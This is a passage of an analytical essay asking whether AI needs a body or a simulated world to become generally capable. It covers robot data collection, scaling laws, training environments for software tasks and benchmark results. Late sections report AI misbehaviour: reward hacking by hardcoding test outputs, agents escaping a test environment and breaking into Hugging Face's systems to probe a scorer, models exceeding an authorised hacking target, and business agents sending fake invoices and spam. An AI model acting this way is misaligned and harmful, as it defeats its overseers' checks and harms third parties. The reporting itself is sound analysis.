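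The roboticist Alan Winfield reached a similarly discouraging figure by counting energy. In Winfield's *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the energy needed to evolve a creature is E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. He guessed that testing one creature with a brain as complex as a human's would take 0.1 exajoules, about what a one-gigawatt power station generates in three years. He then multiplied by a million to cover population, generations, other species and failed runs:

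0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 exajoules

This is nearly 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate of about 539 exajoules a year. Winfield called the factor of a million very optimistic. But his figure for a single creature extrapolates from a worm with 302 neurons to a brain with 85 billion, so it could be far too high or far too low. He also reports from long experience that each extra 1% of fidelity in a simulator takes far more than 1% extra resources.

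These estimates are strong evidence against copying evolution in full. They provide much less evidence about AI that learns from human data, or about worlds designed for teaching.

### Worlds that grow with the learner

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed keeping only the part of evolution that might matter most, the way organisms create opportunities for other organisms. Gazelles make cheetahs possible, for example, and cheetahs provide a home for microbes. An algorithm that kept inventing new challenges and agents able to meet them might eventually produce general AI without a planet-sized computer. Clune thought this approach was more likely to produce general AI first than assembling a machine from hand-designed parts, but he was very uncertain. He also thought generating the environments was the hardest part.

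His group's program POET started with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot did well enough, POET copied the course and altered it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. It tried all the current robot controllers on the new course, and kept the course only if it was neither too hard for all of them nor too easy. The best controller then continued to learn on the new course. When a controller was stuck on a course, replacing it with one from another course often improved performance greatly.

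POET's courses could vary only in their hills, gaps and tree stumps. It could never produce a door or a game of chess, because its designers had given it no way to describe either. Clune therefore wanted a language that could describe any learning environment, and proposed using a neural network to generate them.

In an early test, one network generated images to train a second network to recognise real handwritten digits. The researchers adjusted the first network according to how well the second one did. The second network learned the task even though the images looked nothing like digits, so training material doesn't have to resemble reality to be useful. But the researchers still used real digits to judge which generated images were good. Doing the same for general intelligence would be much harder, because it has no agreed test.

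DeepMind tried open-ended training on a larger scale with XLand, a three-dimensional world in which software generates the terrain and the rules of multiplayer games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training successive generations of agents, each of which first learned from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents showed broad ability on games kept out of training and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for people.

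XLand counts against the strongest form of the hard-paths hypothesis, because varied practice in a simple world produced agents that could handle unfamiliar games. But those games came from the same generator as the training games, so the result doesn't show that the agents could do anything outside XLand, such as write a program or fold a shirt.

World models such as Genie now partly remove POET's limit, because a sentence can describe far more than a list of gap widths can. But there is still little evidence that training in Genie's worlds makes an agent more capable elsewhere.

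### Which details matter for which task

A simulator can leave out a detail if changing it would never change the best action for the task. To plan how to make tea, for example, a robot needs to know whether the kettle is full and whether the water has boiled. A simulation could represent the kettle with just those two yes-or-no facts and treat every attempt to lift it as successful. A policy trained there could learn to fill the kettle before switching it on, which is also the right order in a real kitchen.

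The same simulation can't teach the robot to pick up an egg. If two fingers hold an egg of weight W from opposite sides, each has to press with a force of at least:

N = W / 2μ

μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and shell. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger needs to press with 0.6 newtons, but if the shell is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs to press with 1.5 newtons. A policy that learned to use just enough force on the dry egg would drop the wet one. It could press harder every time, but then it would have to learn how much force breaks the shell.

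How much detail an environment needs depends on what the agent has to learn. In *Minecraft*, an agent can learn that it needs wood before it can make a pickaxe, but it can learn almost nothing about grip. For general AI, the amount of detail needed depends on how we define general AI. If it must do kitchen work, it needs information about friction and breakage from somewhere. If it only has to match people at reasoning, writing and research, it may need to know that eggs are fragile but not how hard to hold one.

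Extra detail can slow learning. Simulating the air currents above the kettle takes longer, so the robot gets fewer attempts, even though the currents don't affect when it should switch the kettle on.

### The designer's cap

Christiano's reasoning implies that a designer can leave out most of nature's detail, but designers may not know which details to keep. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that a simulator can produce only situations that its physics engine and object library allow. They call this an "ontology cap" and contrast it with real environments, which regularly produce failures, demands and hostile behaviour that nobody foresaw. POET's missing doors are an earlier example of the same limit.

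Ding and Wang support this with a structural argument, not an experiment. They accept that simulation has worked for robot hands and four-legged robots, but maintain that it is insufficient in general. They propose, but had not run, a test that trains the same model on equal amounts of data from a real commercial environment, a high-fidelity simulation and the model's own output. They would consider their claim weakened if data from the real environment neither made the model learn more efficiently nor delayed its degradation.

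The cap is too strict as stated. The people who programmed the rules of Go did not anticipate the strategies that emerged from self-play. A few rules can generate more situations than any designer could list, and other learning agents create situations that are hard to predict. Simulated robots also find tricks that their designers never intended. But the designer still limits what the simulation is built from, so a robot that practices in a simulated kitchen with no model of heat cannot learn there that food burns.

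The alternative Ding and Wang favour is a commercial platform, not a robot body. Agents on such platforms place orders and can check whether a payment cleared or a parcel arrived. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their reasoning also applies to a code repository. Even if simulators have a cap, a learner can avoid it by acting in a real environment, and some real environments are digital.

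Real environments can still be inconsistent. Search engines shuffle their results, and prices change between visits. Ding and Wang calculate that if each step of a six-step purchase has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole purchase succeeds only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, of the time. They also estimate that 1,000 learning attempts in an environment that responds correctly 80% of the time are worth about 800 in one that always does. This assumes the learner can recognise and discard the wrong responses, for example by checking whether a parcel arrived. A robot that practises only in a simulator with the wrong friction cannot do this, because the error is the same every time and the robot has nothing to check it against.

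## Is a physical body an easier way to learn about the world?

The main argument for giving a learner a physical body is that the most detailed and consistent environment already exists, and developers only have to put a robot in it. In a real kitchen, eggs and worktops behave correctly without anyone programming them, so a robot that practises there can't learn the wrong friction. Anything the robot tries, including things no designer thought of, has real consequences.

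### The case for a body

*A call for embodied AI* argues that a body also matches up the senses without extra work. When a robot drops a spoon, its camera, microphone and force sensors all register the event at once, so the robot can learn that the sight, the clatter and the loss of weight belong together. Somebody who builds a dataset from the internet has to pair pictures with sounds and descriptions. Embodied agents should therefore avoid much of the labour of collecting data, according to the paper. So far, robotics companies have found that collecting data still takes a lot of labour, and many pay people to steer robots through each task.

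In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't emerge without embodiment. They say even abstract planning depends on the body that will carry out the plan. To choose a feasible route, a planner must account for how much headroom a doorway leaves and how much weight a floor will bear, and a child-sized robot needs a different route from one the size of a truck. That is true, but someone can simply give the planner the robot's height and weight.

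They also argue that language leaves out too much. Their example is whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. They say any explanation eventually rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. But then the belief depends on other people's bodies, and a system with no body could rely on their reports, just as someone who has never eaten a banana can.

The broadest argument is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an August 2025 workshop, makes this argument and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It adds that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. It also suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that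 embodiment may be key to real general intelligence.

Every known intelligence would have a body even if bodies contributed nothing to thinking. They all evolved, and natural selection works only on things that survive and reproduce, so it could not have produced an intelligence without a body. They are also all made of living cells, but few people conclude from this that AI will need cells.

All three papers also count simulated bodies as embodiment. Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as "physical, biological, or simulated", and they recommend building realistic artificial worlds for such systems. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows virtual environments. Most of these arguments therefore favour learners that act over learners that only read, but they favour a physical robot over a simulated one only if acting is easier in the real world than in a simulation.

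Tan and Jaiswal's one argument specific to the physical world is about how people will recognize general AI. Because there is no agreed test, they think a system has to convince people, and they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has operated a robot through long, uncontrolled trials in the real world. If they are right, such trials could decide which system people call the first general AI, but they would not affect which kind developers can build first.

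### Children learn from much less

The four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake for about 16,000 hours and can pour a drink and open a cupboard they have never seen. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) describes a robot model trained on more than 500,000 hours of recorded physical activity, over 30 times as much. The model still needed about an hour of robot data for each new task.

Fellous and colleagues ask what AI could learn from infants, who acquire language from limited data with the help of their bodies and other people. Having a body is only one possible explanation for the child's advantage. Children also start with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and those brains may learn more from each hour of experience than today's networks do. A present-day network might therefore learn less than a child even if a developer put it in a robot with similar surroundings.

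If a better method let robots learn as much from an hour of experience as a child does, they would need far less data, and physical practice would look much more feasible. With current methods, the amount of data matters a great deal.

### What practice in the real world costs

Tan and Jaiswal describe the real world as real-time, uncontrollable and non-repeatable, which is why they consider it a convincing test. These properties also make it a difficult place to learn.

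A physical robot can't gather experience faster than real time. The Isaac Lab simulation of a robot arm learning to open a drawer reached 1.6 million steps a second. A real arm taking 30 actions a second would need about 15 hours to take that many steps.

The physical world also doesn't reset itself between attempts. After a robot folds a box, somebody has to hand it another flat one, and after it breaks an egg, somebody has to clean the floor. A simulator can restore the exact arrangement that led to a mistake, so that the policy can try again from there. It can also run a thousand copies of that arrangement at once, which would take a thousand robots in the real world. Once one robot has learned something, though, developers can easily copy its network to any number of similar robots.

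A robot that learns by trial and error in the real world will make mistakes, which can damage objects or the robot itself. Generalist has seen its robots improvise, for example by shaking a bag to settle its contents, and notes that such behaviour can be a strength or a liability. Developers can limit the damage by using slow movements and soft objects, but then the robot learns less about fast movements and fragile objects.

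### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the data available for training robots with the data used to train language models. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset that combined video with a robot's movements came to about one year.

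In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg described the same figure as the reading time for the text alone. That version is easy to check. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens at 0.75 words each, and a person reads 250 words a minute:

10 trillion × 0.75 / 250 = 30 billion minutes = 500 million hours

This is 57,000 years of reading around the clock, or 86,000 years at 16 hours a day, so Goldberg's figure is about right. It would be larger today, because the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

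Goldberg does not say how many hours he counts in a year, but he seems to mean all 8,760 hours of the calendar year, which would make 100,000 years 876 million hours. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data over four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. With 8,760-hour years, that is at most seven seconds per package, which is plausible for a sorting machine. With working years of 2,000 hours, it would be less than 1.6 seconds, which seems too fast.

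A robot running 16 hours a day records 5,840 hours a year, so the time needed to match that total is:

1,000 robots: 876,000,000 / (1,000 × 5,840) = 150 years

100,000 robots: 876,000,000 / (100,000 × 5,840) = 1.5 years

If Goldberg's imaginary reader stops for eight hours a night, the answers fall to 100 years and one year.

So a large enough fleet could close the gap quickly, but it would be expensive. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay on the blog IT Can Think, guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year and collecting varied data would cost about a billion dollars. At the same rate, 100,000 robots would cost $150 billion over 18 months. If people steered the robots in eight-hour shifts, the fleet would need 200,000 operators. Robots would probably get cheaper at that scale, but operators might not.

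The essay itself is more optimistic. It aims for two trillion tokens and assumes that a robot yields ten useful tokens a second, which would take one robot more than 6,000 years of continuous work. Allowing for wasted time, the essay raises this to 70,000 robot-years. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for the help of simulation and by ten again for video of people:

70,000 / 1,000 / 10 / 10 = 0.7 years

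The last two divisions probably lower the estimate too much. One robot-year plus ten years of simulation and ten years of video is 21 years of data, not 100, so the fleet would need more than three years. The essay reaches its three-year figure by assuming that the benefits of simulation and video multiply, and acknowledges that this may be false.

All these calculations treat every hour as equally useful. More than four million industrial robots were working in factories in 2023, according to the same essay, but a welding arm that repeats one movement all year provides very little new information after the first day. Varied experience is harder to get because it requires new objects, rooms and tasks, and a robot that can't yet cope with new rooms can do little paid work in them.

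Goldberg proposes combining learning with older engineering methods, such as hand-written motion planning, until a robot is reliable enough to sell for one job. The robot can then collect data while it earns money, as Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines do. Goldberg has a stake in this approach through Ambi. At Ambi's average rate of 5.5 years of data a year, though, closing the 100,000-year data gap he describes would take about 18,000 years.

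### Recording people instead of robots

The usual way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of this work gives just eight hours of data. Generalist says operators tend to work slowly because they can't feel forces, don't see well and have to deal with lag. Physical Intelligence, another robotics start-up, spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model. Scale AI, which sells training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*.

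Recording people as they do ordinary things with their own hands is cheaper. CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* reports that Generalist developed controllers resembling mechanical gloves and sent them to thousands of people, who wear them at home while they fold boxes or open bags of crisps. They feel the objects directly and work at normal speed. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* put the company's total at 270,000 hours of data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week.

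Video from cameras that people wear is cheaper still, because it doesn't need special controllers. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of such video. A year earlier, Goldberg had argued that video was unreliable for teaching robots because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat images, and he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Dyna reports that its model learned to twist open a bottle cap with two five-fingered robot hands after only 13 minutes of additional data. Dyna sells robots and published its results in a press release, but if independent tests confirm such results, they will show that Goldberg was too pessimistic about video.

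| Collection | Hours | Years of 8,760 hours | Who or what did the moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, first model | 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | 193,000 | 22 | Sorting machines |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Mostly people |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | People |

Dyna describes its million hours as 170 years because it counts only waking hours. Whether or not sleeping hours are included, the collection is less than 0.2% of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

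The two largest collections in the table contain no robot data. Generalist's model learned first from recordings of people's movements, then from about an hour of robot practice for each task. The recordings still depend on human bodies, but the companies built these large collections without robots, which is evidence against the idea that a robot's own experience is the easiest way for it to learn.

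### What the trained robots can do

Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where its previous model averaged 64%. The averages come from three tasks:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

*Source: Generalist.*

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. In unbroken runs it folded 86 T-shirts, serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. After *n* successes in a row, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 3.5% for the T-shirts and less than 0.2% for the blocks. These limits would be too low if the company published its best runs. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success,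 and that some jobs need even higher rates.

The first column of the table is good evidence that recordings of people can help robots. Without earlier training, the robots mostly failed, so what they learned from the recordings must carry over from human hands to robot grippers. But GEN-1 had practised each of these tasks, while a household robot would constantly meet new ones.

Robots do much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In Hickok's tests, the best vision-language-action model working alone succeeded in only 24 of 45 attempts with the real arm, and DreamZero completed about 40% of the steps in tasks it hadn't been trained on. Dyna claims its model works at production speed and quality at new sites without further training. That would be a large advance, but a customer's hotel or laundry is a narrower setting than a stranger's home.

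Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. It does this through in-context learning, in which the demonstration becomes part of the model's input and the network's weights don't change. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Ten small adjustments to the weights, using five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83%. Generalist says it did not train the model to learn this way and can't fully explain why it does. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked on a real robot, although the original training data contained no simulation.

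The tasks were short, such as opening a zip or a lid, and Generalist calls the absolute performance modest, according to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026). A household chore is a series of such actions. If a chore has five steps, each step succeeds 83% of the time, and the robot can't notice a failure and try again, it completes the chore 39% of the time (0.83<sup>5</sup>). At 59% per step, it completes the chore 7% of the time.

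Predictions for general-purpose robots still differ widely. Goldberg said in 2025 that humanoid robots would not match the claims made for them within ten years. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, recently predicted that in three to ten years humanoids will be able to do most tasks in an unfamiliar place from a simple instruction, according to CzechCrunch. He said a main obstacle is the difficulty of transferring skills from one task to another.

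### Does more robot data keep helping?

In language models, prediction error has fallen smoothly as developers added data, which let them plan larger models with some confidence. Generalist claims to have found a similar scaling law for robots:

L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub> / D)<sup>α</sup>

L is the model's error when it predicts the next movement in a task, D is the amount of earlier training data, and D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Halving the error takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as much data, which would be four times as much if α were 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if α were 0.1.

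To test this, Generalist trained models on different amounts of data and then adapted each one to 16 sets of tasks. More data reduced the error on all 16. It also raised success rates on real robots, as judged by evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

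Dyna claims that a scaling law also holds for video of people. It raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90% by adding such video and leaving the later training unchanged.

Both results are encouraging, but the formula can't hold forever. It implies that the error falls to zero with enough data, but nobody could predict every movement exactly, because two people fold the same shirt differently. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee better work, because some errors in a movement are harmless and others make the robot drop a glass. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount. If so, nobody can predict from the total hours of data how soon robots will be able to work in any home.

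### How the laboratories bet

OpenAI closed its robotics division after its work with the Rubik's cube. Urwin (2025), in *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era*, attributes the closure to a shortage of data. By September 2025, the company was hiring for a new robotics team, with openings in data collection, touch sensors and simulated training environments, and it had applied for a trademark that covered humanoid robots. OpenAI had not announced its plans. Urwin suggests that it wants robots partly because they could supply its models with real-time data as it works towards general AI.

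DeepMind took the opposite view of embodiment but didn't rely mainly on physical robots either. Ngo, who worked there as a research engineer before 2020, told the podcast Manifold that DeepMind did strikingly little work on language. He thinks this was because its leaders believed "you needed grounded, embodied data in order to be intelligent". Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been neuroscientists. DeepMind had also succeeded with AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, and the natural next step was to let agents play against one another in richer simulated worlds, such as XLand. Ngo's account is one former employee's recollection, but it fits what DeepMind published.

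So one laboratory gave up robots because they supplied too little data, and the other believed bodies mattered but mostly simulated them. Neither acted as if physical robots were the easiest route to general AI. OpenAI's return to robotics does little to change this conclusion, because Urwin attributes its timing to the money the company has since raised and the abilities of its newer models. OpenAI developed those models without robots and can now build on them for robotics.

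## How far has AI come without a body?

OpenAI developed its newer models without robots. Developers usually train such models first to predict text, images and sometimes video made by people, then use reinforcement learning to teach them to do tasks in software. Ma and Narayanan expected embodied AI first because of the difficulty of simulating a world, but neither stage of this training runs into that difficulty.

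### Borrowed experience

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on each token is:

error = −log<sub>2</sub> p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and training adjusts the network's weights to make p larger. Suppose a story says, "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it shattered." A model that gave "shattered" a probability of 1/16 has an error of four bits, while one that gave it 1/2 has an error of one bit. Learning that glass breaks on stone lowers the error. The model can learn this without a body because many of the people who wrote its training text have dropped a glass or seen one fall.

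So the model relies on experience that people gained through their bodies over thousands of years. An AI company gets the records of that experience for little more than the cost of copying and processing the files.

Philosophers dispute whether a model trained this way knows what "glass" means. Bender and Koller argue that nobody can get meaning out of symbols alone, while Mollo and Millière think the internal states of a text-only model can refer to things outside language. Ma and Narayanan, who describe both positions, say their argument works either way, because they claim only that intelligence needs grounding, wherever that grounding comes from.

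A more practical weakness is that text records what other people did. A model trained on old bug reports learns what programmers tend to write after an error message, including their usual mistakes, but it doesn't learn whether its own correction would have worked.

### Practising in software

To find out, the model has to make the correction and run the program. Suppose an online shop has a bug that makes it add sales tax before subtracting a customer's discount. A training environment built around this bug would work as follows:

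1. **Starting state.** A computer loads a copy of the shop's code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug.
2. **Tools.** The model can read files, edit them, run commands and see the output.
3. **Task.** A written request describes the problem, as a customer or colleague might.
4. **Check.** When the model stops, a script runs tests that the model hasn't seen. With a $10 discount and 8% tax, a $100 item should cost $97.20. Other tests confirm that the rest of the shop still works.
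5. **Reward.** The attempt earns one point if every test passes and none otherwise. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

Many developers run a batch of attempts at the same task and subtract the batch's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, the average is 0.2, so each success counts as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2. If all 100 fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the batch.

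This runs into the bandwidth problem that Turing noticed in 1950, that a pupil can't get much information from rewards alone. If a model succeeds with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries on average:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

The reward carries one bit of information per attempt if the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. An attempt can take hours, so the reward provides far less information per second than any of the senses. The method works because the model has already learned so much from prediction. A new network typing random characters would almost never fix the tax bug, but a model that has read millions of programs sometimes will, and training can build on those successes.

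The environment is also exact. A copied repository matches the original character for character, so a fix that works on the copy works on the original. A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, is exact in the same way. It has no physical properties, such as friction, for developers to estimate, and they can copy and reset it as easily as a simulator.

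But the code is only part of a working shop. The repository doesn't include customers, a payment company or a manager who changes her mind, so a developer who wants them in the environment has to simulate them. Fidelity is then a problem again, but the hard part is simulating people rather than physics.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that a large AI company could spend about $1 billion on such environments if it gave them a twentieth of its budget. That would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Training on one hard programming task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in computing. Running 1,000 robots for a year would also cost roughly $1 billion, according to a guess on the blog IT Can Think. Nobody knows whether a model would learn more from the environments or the robots, but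 the company could reuse the environments in later training runs and wouldn't have to wait a year for the data.

### When the check is wrong

Even in an exact environment, the test that grades the model can be wrong. If the test for the tax bug mistakenly expected $98, the model would get no reward for the correct price. Even careful experts make such mistakes. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

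A model can also pass a correct test without doing the work, for example by making the shop return $97.20 whenever somebody buys the item in the test. OpenAI's models have gone much further. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the public learned in July that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

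OpenAI then built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a marked improvement, though OpenAI ran its own test on its own models.

Much valuable work has no clear check. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of paid freelance projects such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI judge. The developers calibrated the judge on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted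 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

In one project, for example, a client wanted GPT-5.5 to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the model in design software to notice this, which AI systems still do poorly. If developers used an AI judge to give rewards, they would probably train AI systems to produce convincing fakes.

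Redwood Research therefore expects AI's abilities on easily checked tasks to run ahead of its usefulness. The results so far fit that expectation.

### Results on digital tasks

Mathematics is where AI's answers can be checked most clearly, and where it has some of its highest scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems whose answers a program can verify. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score on the original problems was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

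ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Ma and Narayanan's argument, because the agent has to learn by acting. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the agent must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored close to zero in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

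GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

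| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

*Source: ARC Prize. Costs rounded to the nearest $1,000; two intermediate settings omitted.*

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining a model's reasoning and condensing its history gave a truer picture of Sol's ability.

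Astra's score with the Standard harness is better for comparing models, while its score with the Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people would use it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The "typical person" is the median among those who finished a level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

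These games carry very little information compared with a kitchen, so Astra's performance is evidence that an agent can explore, form hypotheses and learn causes in a low-bandwidth environment. It is weaker evidence about messier environments, because in the games the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks and cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so they don't show what share of all the tasks each model completed. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

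METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its current test contains too few tasks that long.

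Even an accurate 16-hour horizon would be less impressive than it sounds. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t would be:

P = 2<sup>−t/16</sup>, with t in hours

It would then be 80% reliable on tasks that take about five hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks that take about 14 minutes. Real mistakes aren't spread this evenly, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

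Time horizons also describe some kinds of work badly. They are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer, which is roughly true of programming. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but complete in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

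AI systems score lower on the index than they do elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, which took professionals over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each on average. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Part of that rise comes from better conditions, since each system now gets up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticises its drafts. But Fable 5 also did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar set-up, although it had three times the budget per project.

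None of this work requires a robot, but AI still fails at about five-sixths of it. A lack of physical experience may contribute to some failures, such as those in architecture, but it can't easily explain poor animation or AI's failure to inspect its own files.

### Can an agent earn money online?

Every freelance project begins with a client who has decided what needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession. Ma and Narayanan's example of intelligence without a body is more ambitious because their agent has to find its own work.

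Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its goal is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, data processing or small software products, then expand whichever earns the most. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past tests designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas. They also assume that running the model costs almost nothing.

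Several companies have since tried something similar. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a computer, $350 and an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent improved the app's code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, and the balance fell to $250.50.

The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Most of the agents put themselves to sleep for most of the time.

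Running the models cost about $2,800, while the agents spent $360 on purchases. If computing were free, as Ma and Narayanan assume, the loss would shrink by almost 90%, but revenue wouldn't change.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closest to the imagined agent, because the models choose their own business ideas and compete for real profit. Eight of the resulting businesses, including ones selling letters from Santa and same-day funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

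These are poor results, but three days is little time to start a business, and the trials had no human founders for comparison. Most people would probably also have earned nothing. The fake invoices are more worrying than the lack of revenue, because a sensible person with the same $300 would know that fake invoices couldn't work for long.

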